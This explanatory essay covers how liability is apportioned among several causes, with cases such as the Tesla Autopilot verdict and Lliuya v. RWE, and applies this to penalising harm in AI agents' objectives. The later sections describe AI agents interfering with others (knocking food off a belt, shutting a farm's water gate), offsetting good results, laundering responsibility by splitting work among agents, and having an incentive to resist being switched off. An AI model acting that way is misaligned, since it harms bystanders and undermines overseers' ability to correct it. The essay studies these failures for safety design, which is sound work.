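Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports a full compensatory award of about $129 million. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's part as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. Dividing these amounts by Tesla's 33% share gives full awards of about $59 million and $70 million.

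| | Full award | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | about $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | about $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | about $129 million | $42.6 million |

The other $86 million or so was McGee's share. Florida generally applies several liability, so the plaintiffs lost whatever part of that sum his settlement didn't cover. Joint and several liability would have let them seek it from Tesla.

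The result could have been very different if McGee had been the one hurt. According to the Marquette article, a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing in most states, and most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver.

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. McGee's share of the fault didn't reduce this sum, but it may do so indirectly on appeal. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the *net* compensatory damages of $42.6 million. That limit would be about $128 million, which would cut the punitive award by more than a third. A limit of three times the full $129 million would be $387 million and wouldn't reduce the award.

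Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. Tesla argues that McGee alone was to blame. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, adds that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla should have limited where Autopilot would work, used cameras to check that drivers were watching the road, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane.

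McGee's carelessness doesn't by itself excuse Tesla. Courts rarely let one person's careless act release an earlier wrongdoer, and driver inattention was the danger the camera checks were meant to guard against. The Chamber has a stronger argument if the car was reasonably safe by 2019 standards, because then Tesla did nothing wrong and its share should be zero.

### 0.38% of a flood defence

Several liability is especially important when there are too many contributors for any victim to sue them all. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, owns a home in Huaraz, near a glacial lake that he says is filling with meltwater and could burst. In 2015 he sued the German power company RWE, asking it to pay 0.38% of the cost of protecting his property, or about €17,000, because it had produced about that share of the world's greenhouse gas emissions since the Industrial Revolution.

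In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that a large emitter can in principle be liable for such a share. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* explains that the court treated RWE's emissions as a but-for cause on the facts Lliuya alleged. Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to the effect, unlike Able's push. But the same reasoning would make everyone who has ever driven a car a but-for cause of the melting.

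German law also excludes liability for harms nobody could reasonably have expected. The court held that RWE could have known about the effects of its emissions since the mid-1960s. RWE also argued that its share was too small to count, but the judges said they had to compare it with the shares of other emitters, not with the total. By that standard RWE's share was substantial, since one study ranked it 42nd among the world's largest emitters.

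That comparison is a practical way to exclude ordinary drivers, but it makes liability depend on how emissions are divided among companies. If a hundred independent firms had owned RWE's power stations, each firm's share might have been too small to make it liable, even though the glacier would have melted just as fast.

The court also said that RWE's permits were no defence, because liability for interference with property depends on the resulting harm, not on whether the conduct was lawful. The German claim therefore differs from a negligence claim, in which a company that took reasonable care owes nothing.

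Lliuya lost because the court's experts put the chance of a flood threatening his home within 30 years at only 1%. He wanted the court to multiply that figure by two to four to reflect the mountain's growing instability, but the judges said the risk would still be below 5%, which was too low. They therefore never had to order a company to pay its share. If Lliuya had won, he would still have needed to find the other 99.62% of the cost elsewhere.

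### Defective software in Europe

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) protects victims from much of this risk. It makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by their defective products, even if they were not at fault. It treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

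If several companies are liable under the directive for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable, which means the victim can claim the full loss from any of them. Suppose a robot injures someone because of a defect in an AI system that another company supplied. The victim can claim the full loss from either the robot maker or the AI supplier, and the two companies then settle their shares under national law. A robot maker can agree in advance not to pursue a very small software supplier for its share, but that agreement doesn't reduce the victim's claim.

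A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce a company's liability. If a hacker exploits a security flaw that makes a product defective, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the amount.

Under these rules, McGee would have been a third party to the Key Largo crash. If a court had found the car defective and valued the losses the same way, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensation and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. If McGee had been injured, the court could have reduced his compensation because he wasn't watching the road.

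The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for work. It exempts free software developed outside any business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. Liability also requires a defective product, and there may not be one if several AI agents each worked as intended but together caused harm.

### Where the AI's share goes

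No American state has made companies strictly liable for AI products, according to Nguyen and colleagues. In discrimination cases, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides liability among developers and deployers according to their relative fault. In most other cases a jury would have to decide each party's percentage of fault. Jurors may want to assign some of it to the AI system itself, but the law doesn't allow this because an AI system isn't a legal person and can't pay.

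Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign an AI system's share of the fault. In a preregistered experiment, 199 Americans acted as jurors and each judged two of four scenarios involving a victim, an AI system, its user and the company that deployed it. The scenarios included a fake kidnapping by voice cloning and an AI system that deleted business data. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the four parties. The researchers then told them the AI couldn't bear any fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

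Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both scenarios, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI at least once. Participants did this more often when the company had contributed to the harm, in about 40% of judgments about a leaked manuscript and 37% of those about the deleted data. They did so in 16% of judgments about the fake kidnapping and 10% of those about a harmful weight-loss plan, which the researchers had designed so that the company played no causal part.

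Three participants at first divided the fault for the leaked manuscript identically, but they reassigned the AI's 15% differently. The last column shows how much of a $100,000 loss the victim could recover if a court deducted the victim's own share.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI | Victim could recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | – |
| One participant, second time | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $90,000 |
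| Another | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $88,000 |
| The third | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $75,000 |

The first participant moved the AI's whole share to the company. The second divided it among the remaining parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third gave the victim and the user the AI's whole share plus part of the company's.

Participants blamed the AI in 97 judgments that passed the checks. In 71 of these (73%), some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. Much of this was proportional scaling, but after allowing for that, the victim or the user still received extra fault in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

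Whether this is a mistake depends on who should be responsible for the AI's share of the fault. An employer generally has to pay for an employee's share. In a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court added the two shares together. The total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold, so the employer became jointly and severally liable. If an AI system is like an employee, the company should take on the AI's whole share, and most of the participants' second answers were wrong. But if the user misused a system that worked properly, it may be reasonable to assign more of the fault to the user.

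In the final round, the researchers taught participants some of the rules for turning fault into money and showed them the resulting payments as they entered their percentages. Few participants moved a party's percentage across a threshold that would have sharply changed the payments. Those who did gave new arguments about the facts and didn't mention the rule or the money. People who judge short written stories on their own may behave differently from a real jury, which hears witnesses and deliberates.

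Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This would help a victim when the jury shifts fault from a rich company to a user who can't pay, as long as the company was partly at fault. It wouldn't help when the jury shifts fault to the victim, because a court deducts the victim's share before applying the rule. The victim's share of the fault rose in 40 of the 71 judgments. To protect those victims, a court would have to tell the jury to count the AI's conduct as the company's.

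### Two careless neighbours who owe nothing

Liability rules also affect how people behave before any harm occurs. Suppose A and B each light a bonfire near a house worth 100. Tending a fire properly costs 10, and either fire will certainly destroy the house if neglected. If both tend their fires, they spend 20 in total and the house survives.

Under but-for liability, A owes 100 if A alone is careless. If both are careless, neither fire is a but-for cause of the loss, so neither neighbour owes anything.

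| | B takes care | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | A pays 10, B pays 10 | A pays 10, B pays 100 |
| A is careless | A pays 100, B pays 10 | A pays 0, B pays 0 |

An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own conduct. If both neighbours are careless, either one would pay 10 instead of 0 by taking care, so neither does. The house burns down and its owner bears the whole loss. Lando and Schweizer prove that but-for liability can produce such an equilibrium whenever the losses each party caused under the but-for test add up to less than the total loss from their carelessness.

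In 1980, the economist Steven Shavell proved that but-for liability always allows an equilibrium in which everyone takes the right amount of care. Many economists concluded that courts did not need a wider test of causation to prevent carelessness. But courts do impose liability in cases that do not meet the but-for test, and Wright took this as evidence that Shavell's theory fails.

Both results are correct. If A expects B to take care, carelessness would cost A 100, so A takes care as well, and B reasons the same way. Shavell's equilibrium is the top left cell of the table, and Lando and Schweizer's is the bottom right. They write in their conclusion that in some circumstances no efficient equilibrium exists, but this must be a slip, since they prove Shavell's result themselves.

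It is harder to predict which equilibrium people will reach. Carelessness costs A nothing if B is careless too, but 100 if B takes care, so A can expect to gain from it only if A is more than 90% sure that B will be careless. This favours care, but both neighbours are better off if both are careless, and they could secretly agree to be. Lando and Schweizer cite experiments with similar games in which most people at first chose the equivalent of carelessness and only gradually switched.

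The problem is much less serious when carelessness rarely causes harm. Suppose the house is worth 10,000 and each neglected fire spreads only 1% of the time, independently of the other. If both neighbours are careless, the probability that only A's fire spreads is 0.01 × 0.99, so A's expected liability is about 99, and it is cheaper to spend 10 on care. But if the same gust would spread both fires or neither, each neighbour again escapes liability. The rule is therefore least effective against parties whose failures tend to happen together, such as two machines running the same faulty software.

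### Making the payments add up

Lando and Schweizer show that careless equilibria disappear if the careless parties together always pay for the whole loss that their carelessness added. Each neighbour can limit his own cost to 10 by taking care. Both would choose to be careless only if each paid no more than 10, which makes at most 20 in total. But their payments must add up to 100, so at least one neighbour would be better off taking care. The other would then be solely responsible for any fire, and would take care too.

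For this purpose it doesn't matter much how a court divides the 100. It could take 50 from each neighbour or let the owner collect all 100 from one of them. Lando and Schweizer show that the NESS test and the Shapley value both meet the condition.

Courts have an economic reason to hold both parties liable when two careless fires merge. That reason doesn't support liability when lightning is certain to cause the other fire, because the careless party could not have prevented any damage by taking care. On incentives alone, Wisconsin's old rule excusing a railway when its fire merged with a natural one was more defensible than its reputation suggests.

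It also addresses part of the worry that dividing a penalty encourages wrongdoers to recruit partners. A careless neighbour who finds a careless partner cuts his payment from 100 to 50, which is still more than the 10 he would spend on care. With 11 careless neighbours, each would pay only about 9, but tending all 11 fires would cost 110, which is more than the house is worth.

But-for liability can also make parties pay too much. In another of Lando and Schweizer's examples, two firms are each allowed to emit 10 units of pollution, and the loss equals the square of their total emissions. Firm A emits 15 units and firm B emits 25.

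| | B emits 25 | B emits 10 (allowed) | B emits 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A emits 15 | 1,600 | 625 | 225 |
| A emits 10 (allowed) | 1,225 | 400 | 100 |
| A emits 0 | 625 | 100 | 0 |

If both firms had kept to their limits, the loss would have been 400, so their excess emissions added 1,600 − 400 = 1,200. Under but-for liability, each firm owes the amount by which the loss would have fallen if it alone had kept to its limit. A owes 1,600 − 1,225 = 375, and B owes 1,600 − 625 = 975. Together they owe 1,350, which is 150 more than the excess loss, because each unit does more damage when there is already more pollution. Part of the damage would have been avoided if *either* firm had kept to its limit, and both firms pay for that part.

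Each firm's Shapley share is the average of what its excess adds when it comes first and when it comes second. A's excess adds 625 − 400 = 225 if B keeps to its limit and 375 if B doesn't, for an average of 300. B's excess adds 1,225 − 400 = 825 if A keeps to its limit and 975 if A doesn't, for an average of 900. The two shares add up to exactly 1,200.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
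| But-for liability | 375 | 975 | 1,350 |
| Shapley shares | 300 | 900 | 1,200 |

With these emissions, both rules discourage carelessness because both cover the excess loss. The Shapley shares have the advantage of not paying the victim more than that loss. The victim bears the remaining 400 under either rule, because the firms were entitled to cause it.

The calculation requires the court to know what the loss would have been at emission levels that never occurred. If the court can't establish this, it may hold both firms jointly liable for the whole 1,200, which still gives them a reason to keep to their limits. Lando and Schweizer warn that joint liability could be unfair to a firm that contributed little, or discourage it from operating at all.

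One argument for preferring the Shapley value to the NESS test comes from a case in which one person's carelessness cancels another's. A doctor prescribes a drug that would kill the patient. The nurse forgets to give it, so the patient survives but suffers a setback from going untreated. Suppose the patient's death would be a harm of 10 and the setback is a harm of 1. Under the NESS test, the nurse owes 1 and the doctor owes nothing, because only the nurse's failure caused the setback.

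The doctor's mistake would have caused a loss of 10 if the nurse had been careful, but it added nothing given the nurse's mistake, so its average contribution is 5. The nurse's mistake would have caused a loss of 1 if the doctor had been careful, but here it reduced the loss from 10 to 1, so its average contribution is (1 − 9)/2 = −4. Because the total loss is only 1, Lando and Schweizer would have the doctor pay 1 and the nurse nothing. This is a sensible way to encourage doctors to prescribe the right drug, but it makes the doctor pay for a setback he didn't cause, just as the Shapley value gives half the responsibility to a fire that arrives after the house has burned down.

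The proofs also assume that the parties act at the same time. If B sees A's untended fire before deciding whether to tend his own, holding A liable for the house may be enough, but the proofs leave that case largely open.

### Weights for each company in the chain

When an AI agent causes harm, one company may have trained the model, another may have written an add-on that lets it search the web, and a third may run the platform. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating a responsibility weight for each party, including the user, from records of how the agent was built and what it did.

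A party's weight is proportional to how much its decisions raised the probability of the harm. The weight is zero if a reasonably informed party in the same role couldn't have foreseen that harm. Because this doesn't depend on what the party actually knew, a company can't lower its weight by skipping safety tests. Whatever remains goes to the institutions that could have prevented or covered the harm, for example through standards, monitoring or compensation schemes, so that the weights add up to 1.

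This leaves the size of the remainder open. Suppose the model developer's decisions raised the probability of a foreseeable harm by 0.6 and the platform's raised it by 0.2. The developer's weight must be three times the platform's, but the weights could be 0.75 and 0.25 with no remainder, or 0.6 and 0.2 with the remaining 0.2 assigned to institutions. Unless the law specifies which institution pays that 0.2, the victim bears that share of the loss, as happens under several liability when a defendant has no money.

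Hu and colleagues tested programs that read the log of an agent's run in progress and predicted whether the run would fail, and the programs did much better than chance on four benchmarks. In one example, the warning signs include a badly aimed search query, which the researchers attribute to the add-on's developer for not limiting what the add-on retrieves. To show that the developer contributed to a failure, someone would still have to replay the run with those limits in place.

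The formula also has the same weakness as but-for liability. If two companies each make a mistake that is enough on its own to cause the harm, both have a weight of zero and institutions receive all the responsibility. Hu and colleagues add a rule that any party with a real and foreseeable contribution must have a positive weight, but by their measure neither company contributed anything. If courts based payments on these weights, the companies would pay nothing, like the two careless neighbours under but-for liability. Shapley values would give each company half the responsibility.

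## What harm an agent's objective should count

The designer of an AI agent has to decide which harms to penalise in the agent's objective before any harm happens, whereas a court divides responsibility afterwards. The designer could penalise all harm, whatever causes it, or only harm that would not have occurred if the agent had done nothing. A third option is to penalise only harm that the agent's acts caused under a test such as NESS, and a fourth is to penalise the agent by its Shapley share of each harm.

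### Three seasons at a reservoir

Suppose an agent and a farm both draw water from a reservoir, and some of the water evaporates. If more than 40 units leave the reservoir in a season, the fish die, which counts as a harm of 100. The table shows the agent's penalty in three seasons, assuming the farm draws the same amount whatever the agent does.

| | (a) Agent 20, farm 20, evaporation 20 | (b) Agent 25, farm 25, evaporation 25 | (c) Agent 20, farm 0, evaporation 45 |
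|---|---|---|---|
| All harm | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Harm relative to inaction | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm the agent caused (but-for test) | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm the agent caused (NESS test) | 100 | 100 | 0 or 100 |
| Shapley share, nature counts as a party | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Shapley share, nature doesn't count | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In season (a), 60 units leave. Without the agent's 20, exactly 40 would have left and the fish would have lived, so the agent is a but-for cause of their deaths. The same is true of the farm and of evaporation. The fish die only when all three outflows occur, so each has a Shapley share of 1/3.

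In season (b), 75 units leave. If we remove any one outflow, 50 units still leave and the fish still die, so no outflow is a but-for cause. Any two outflows are enough to kill the fish, as with the three men pushing the car. NESS therefore counts all three as causes, and each again has a Shapley share of 1/3.

In season (c), evaporation alone kills the fish, and adding the agent's 20 units to any group of causes doesn't change the outcome. As with the smaller of the two polluters, the NESS result depends on whether we may combine the agent's 20 units with only part of the evaporation.

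If nature isn't a party, we treat the evaporated water as already gone. In season (b), only 15 more units can then leave safely, so either the agent's 25 or the farm's 25 is enough to kill the fish. Whichever comes first adds the whole harm, so each has a share of 1/2. In season (a), 20 more units can leave safely, and only both draws together exceed that, so each share is again 1/2.

It seems better to leave nature out when setting penalties. Evaporation doesn't respond to incentives, and if it counts as a party, the agent and the farm together face a penalty of only 67 for a harm of 100 that they could have prevented.

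The penalties also encourage different conduct. Suppose the agent can close the farm's gate. In season (b), an agent penalised for all harm can avoid the penalty by closing the gate and drawing 15 units itself, so that exactly 40 units leave. It keeps more than half of its water, at the farm's expense. If the farm also uses an agent with this objective, each agent has a reason to shut off the other's water first.

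Under the inaction and but-for penalties, the agent has no reason to close the gate in season (b), but also no reason to draw less water. If the farm's agent has the same penalty, both may go on drawing 25 units, a careless equilibrium like that of the two neighbours with bonfires. A Shapley penalty of 50 gives each agent a reason to draw less water, whatever the other does.

But holding back may not save the fish. If the agent cuts its draw to 15 units while the farm still takes 25, the agent's share falls to 0. If the farm also cuts its draw to 15, 55 units leave, the fish die, and both become but-for causes. How much the agent can safely draw therefore depends on what the farm does. This is a problem for any method that plans around anticipated responsibility, meaning the responsibility a plan could bring on the agent under some possible behaviour of the others.

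In season (a), even the inaction penalty rewards closing the gate. The agent's own draw puts the fish at risk, and the agent can remove that risk either by giving up its 20 units or by cutting off the farm's. The penalty prevents the agent from closing the gate only if it counts the farm's lost water as well as harm to the fish.

Penalties based on testing agents one at a time also give owners a reason to split one agent's work among several. One agent that draws 50 units is a but-for cause of the fish's deaths, but if two agents draw 25 each and another 25 units evaporate, neither agent is. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording and investigating what teams of AI agents do, describes this as a way to launder responsibility. To detect it, an investigator replays the events with all the agents suppressed, then with each suppressed in turn, and compares how much harm disappears. If penalties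 follow Shapley shares and nature is not counted as a party, the owner gains nothing by the split, because the two agents' penalties still add up to 100. If nature is counted, the split cuts the owner's total from 100 to 67.

### Choosing a baseline

An inaction penalty compares what happens with a baseline, which is the course of events that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. Other baselines are possible, and early research on this problem was largely about their unwanted effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that learn by collecting rewards. At each step, the agent received

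reward for the task − β × (distance between the actual state and the baseline state)

where β sets the weight of the penalty.

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. In one small simulated world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. Eating the sushi permanently changes the world from its starting state, which the agent's objective penalises. The agent avoids the penalty by knocking the dish off the belt, even though this doesn't help it reach its goal. This is interference, in which an agent blocks other people or natural processes because its objective penalises the changes they would make. At the reservoir, a starting-state baseline would penalise the agent even for evaporation.

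An inaction baseline solves the sushi problem, because the person would also have eaten if the agent had done nothing. But it can reward the agent for undoing its own good results. In another simulated world, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to remove the deviation. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

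They recommended a *stepwise* inaction baseline, which compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing for just the latest step. This baseline penalizes the agent for each change only once, when the change is made, and the agent gains nothing by reversing it. To include delayed effects, the method also simulates what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on.

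*Relative reachability* also measures distance from the baseline differently. If the penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, breaking one vase is penalized as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages, over all possible states of the world, how much harder each is to reach than it would have been from the baseline.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a fault in the stepwise baseline. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. From then on, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. They therefore recommended running the inaction baseline from the start of the task instead.

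The same paper gives a formal test for interference. A penalty creates an incentive to interfere if, when the task reward is removed and only the penalty remains, some course of action scores better than a baseline policy such as doing nothing. In season (b) at the reservoir, a penalty for all harm fails this test because the agent loses 100 by doing nothing and 0 by closing the gate. The other three penalties pass because an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty.

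Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argued that neither form of the inaction baseline works well. Designers want the agent to close a door it opened only as a means to an end, but they don't want it to break a vase it was sent to rescue. An inaction baseline from the start encourages both kinds of offsetting, and a stepwise one encourages neither. Krakovna and colleagues had suggested continuing to reward the agent for as long as the task stays completed. Lindner and colleagues replied that many tasks have no definite end, that this reward could outweigh later side effects, and that it would give the agent a reason to resist being switched off.

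Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving a car on a highway stops acting, the car will probably crash. In a chaotic environment, almost any act eventually changes almost everything, so a penalty on changes that is strong enough to affect the agent's behavior may stop it from acting at all.

Later work has kept the basic method without settling the choice of baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) still uses a stepwise inaction baseline, but penalises only changes for the worse. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends a related method that penalises changes in how well an agent could pursue other goals. It adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent runs, to guarantee a limit on how often violations occur. This helps with choosing β, but not with deciding what the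 agent would otherwise have done.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy that uses the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human as its reference point. For a car on a highway, this reference point makes more sense than inaction, as long as the human has time to take over.

### Counterfactual harm

A penalty on change can't tell a harmful change from a harmless one, which is part of the reason the agent takes the sushi. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by its effect on a particular person's welfare. The harm of an act *a*, in circumstances *x* and with outcome *y*, is

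h = sum over all y* of P(y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here ā is a default act, such as giving no treatment, and y* is an outcome that the default act might have produced. P is the probability of that outcome given everything that actually happened, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The maximum makes only losses count, so a gain in one possible case can't cancel a loss in another.

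The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but treatment 1 kills no one who would have lived without it. Treatment 2 kills 10% of all patients who receive it even though they would have lived untreated, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered. The expected harm is therefore 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

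To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues have it maximise U − λh, where λ is its aversion to harm. They illustrate this with Alice, who has invested $80 and expects a return that follows a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and refund her $80. The default is to leave the investment alone. The expected harms in the table follow from their formula.

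| Act | Expected return | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the investment alone | $100 | $0 |
| Multiply it by 20 | $2,000 | $158 |
| Make the clever trade | $110 | $0 |
| Cancel it | $80 | $51 |

An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. If it also subtracts a penalty for the variance of the return, it lowers the multiple from 20 to 1.6 as the penalty rises, and then cancels the investment altogether. It never chooses the clever trade, which always leaves Alice better off, because the penalty counts ordinary market fluctuations as if the assistant had caused them. Cancelling has an expected harm of $51, since Alice would often have earned more than $80.

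The harm-averse assistant never cancels, but it chooses the clever trade only if λ is at least about 12. Below that, it also multiplies the investment by 20, because the expected gains are about 13 times the expected harm. The definition separates losses the assistant causes from losses the market causes, but someone still has to decide how much extra weight to give the assistant's.

Richens and colleagues also prove that no objective based only on acts, circumstances and outcomes can reliably avoid harm. For any such objective, if outcomes matter to the person and there are at least two alternatives to the default, the effects of the acts could change so that the objective favours a needlessly harmful act. An act is needlessly harmful if another would be at least as good for the person on average and cause less harm. Retraining the agent after the change doesn't help. For example, if a designer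 subtracts points for deaths under treatment 2, the right number of points depends on how many of those patients would otherwise have lived.

Avoiding harm can require giving up very little benefit. In a model of a schizophrenia drug fitted to trial data, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and benefit by only 2%.

The formula does not determine the default act, which must be specified separately. A doctor who withholds the standard treatment harms the patient if the default is to give it, while a passer-by who also withholds it causes no harm if the default is to do nothing. Richens and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because whether an act is harmful depends on what it is compared with.

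One way to avoid choosing a default is to compare acts in pairs. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the harm rate of one act relative to another as the proportion of people who would be worse off under the first act than under the second. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) object that these comparisons can form a cycle when there are three treatments. This happens, for example, if three equally common types of patient would live for these numbers of years under each treatment.

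| | Treatment A | Treatment B | Treatment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Type 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Type 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Choosing A over B leaves only type 2 worse off, while choosing B over A leaves the other two types worse off, so A seems less harmful. By the same reasoning, B is less harmful than C, and C is less harmful than A, which makes the ranking circular. Sawant and Stensrud conclude that doctors should maximise expected utility instead. A less drastic answer is to count years lost rather than patients made worse off. Choosing A over B takes two years from type 2 and gives the other types one year each, so the two treatments are equally harmful and the ranking is no longer circular. Comparing every treatment with the same default also prevents the circularity.

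### A definition based on actual causes

Counterfactual harm has the same trouble with backup causes as the but-for test. Suppose that in season (a) the farm would have drawn whatever water the agent left. If the agent had drawn nothing, 60 units would still have left the reservoir, so the agent's counterfactual harm is 0.

Richens and colleagues deal with such cases by holding some of the effects of an act fixed. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have done so. If we hold fixed that Eve stole nothing, Alice's theft deprived Bob of his clubs. But they don't think we should always do this. Suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. In this case they let Eve's conduct vary and conclude that Alice's shot did Bob no harm overall.

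Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that this gives the analyst too much freedom to get the desired answer. Their own definition uses a default level of welfare in place of a default act. An act harms someone if two conditions hold:

- H1: the person ends up below the default level.
- H2: the act, as opposed to some alternative, caused this outcome as opposed to a better one, under the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition.

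The harm is *strict* if the alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse.

They apply this to a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path. It would hit the other car in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to respond to an alert. So it steers into a safety fence without alerting him, and he is slightly injured. Suppose Bob's welfare is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the car, and that the default is 1. If we hold fixed that the cars didn't collide, Bob would have been unhurt without the turn, so the turn harmed him. The harm isn't strict, because doing nothing would have injured him more. Bob replies that he could have steered around the stationary car if he had been alerted. If he is right, and an alert counts as one of the self-driving car's options, the harm is strict.

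*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines the size of a harm as the gap between the actual outcome and either the default or the better alternative, whichever is lower. For the two treatments, this definition gives different numbers from those of Richens and colleagues. Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% of its patients die and treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of them.

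Beckers and colleagues think it is a mistake to use no treatment as the default, because a doctor who treats nobody would then harm nobody, and so would prefer treating nobody to giving treatment 2. A doctor who only minimises harm would have that preference. Under the objective U − λh, no treatment scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the doctor leaves patients untreated only if λ is greater than 3.

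Richens and colleagues reply with an example in which a soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. The first will shoot him if his officer tries a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper shoots the soldier. Under the rival definition, the officer harmed the soldier, because it lets us hold fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired. Triantafyllou and colleagues raised the same objection with the example of the bodyguard and the assassin, and it is just as strong here.

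Neither definition handles season (b) well. Counterfactual harm is 0 for the agent, even if we hold the farm's draw fixed. Under the rival definition, the agent's draw and the farm's together harmed the fish, but neither did alone. Both papers mainly concern a single agent's act. A designer who wants to discourage this kind of joint harm still needs something like NESS or the Shapley value.

### Inferring harm from an agent's behaviour

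Even with an agreed definition of harm, it may be hard to tell whether an agent expects to cause it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can infer from an agent's decisions and their results. They assume that the agent acts on some causal model of the world, that its beliefs about the effects of each decision match what the observer has seen, and that outcomes are either good or bad.

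The harm of a decision relative to a default is then the probability that the decision turns out badly when the default would have turned out well. Nobody can observe both results on the same occasion, so the data only limit this probability to a range. Let p be the chance of a good outcome under the decision and q the chance under the default. The range that follows from this definition is

max{0, q − p} ≤ harm ≤ min{q, 1 − p}

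The theorem in the paper has a different formula, with a lower limit of max{0, p + q − 1}, but this must be a slip. If both choices always turned out well, that formula would make the harm 1, but the harm is 0 by definition.

For the two treatments, p is 0.8 and q is 0.5, so the probability of harm lies between 0 and 0.2. The true values, 0 and 0.1, both fit this range, so we can't use survival rates to tell the treatments apart. The range is more useful when the decision makes things worse on average. If the fish survive in 90% of seasons when the agent draws nothing and in 60% when it draws 20 units, a well-informed agent must believe that the probability of drawing 20 units causing harm is between 0.3 and 0.4.

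These limits apply only to the conditions in which the observer collected the data. Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour can't rule out any decision if the agent learns that conditions have changed and the observer doesn't know what the agent believes about the change. The ranges also widen if the agent's beliefs are only roughly accurate or its real goal differs from the one it appears to pursue. An overseer who wants a narrower range therefore needs evidence about the agent's model of the world as well as its behaviour.

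### Harm the agent could have prevented

In season (c), the fish would die even if the agent drew no water. Suppose the agent could cover the water, which would reduce evaporation from 45 units to 35. Philosophers distinguish between *doing* harm and *allowing* it, and an agent that doesn't use the cover only allows the fish to die. Of the four penalties, only the penalty for all harm gives the agent a reason to use it.

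Krakovna and colleagues defended this kind of indifference in their 2020 paper. They wrote that doing nothing can have bad results, but the agent doesn't cause them, so they aren't its side effects. Leaving these results out stops the agent from taking people's food. This argument is strongest when the agent knows little about what is harmful. An agent that knew people like to eat sushi would have no harm to prevent at the conveyor belt.

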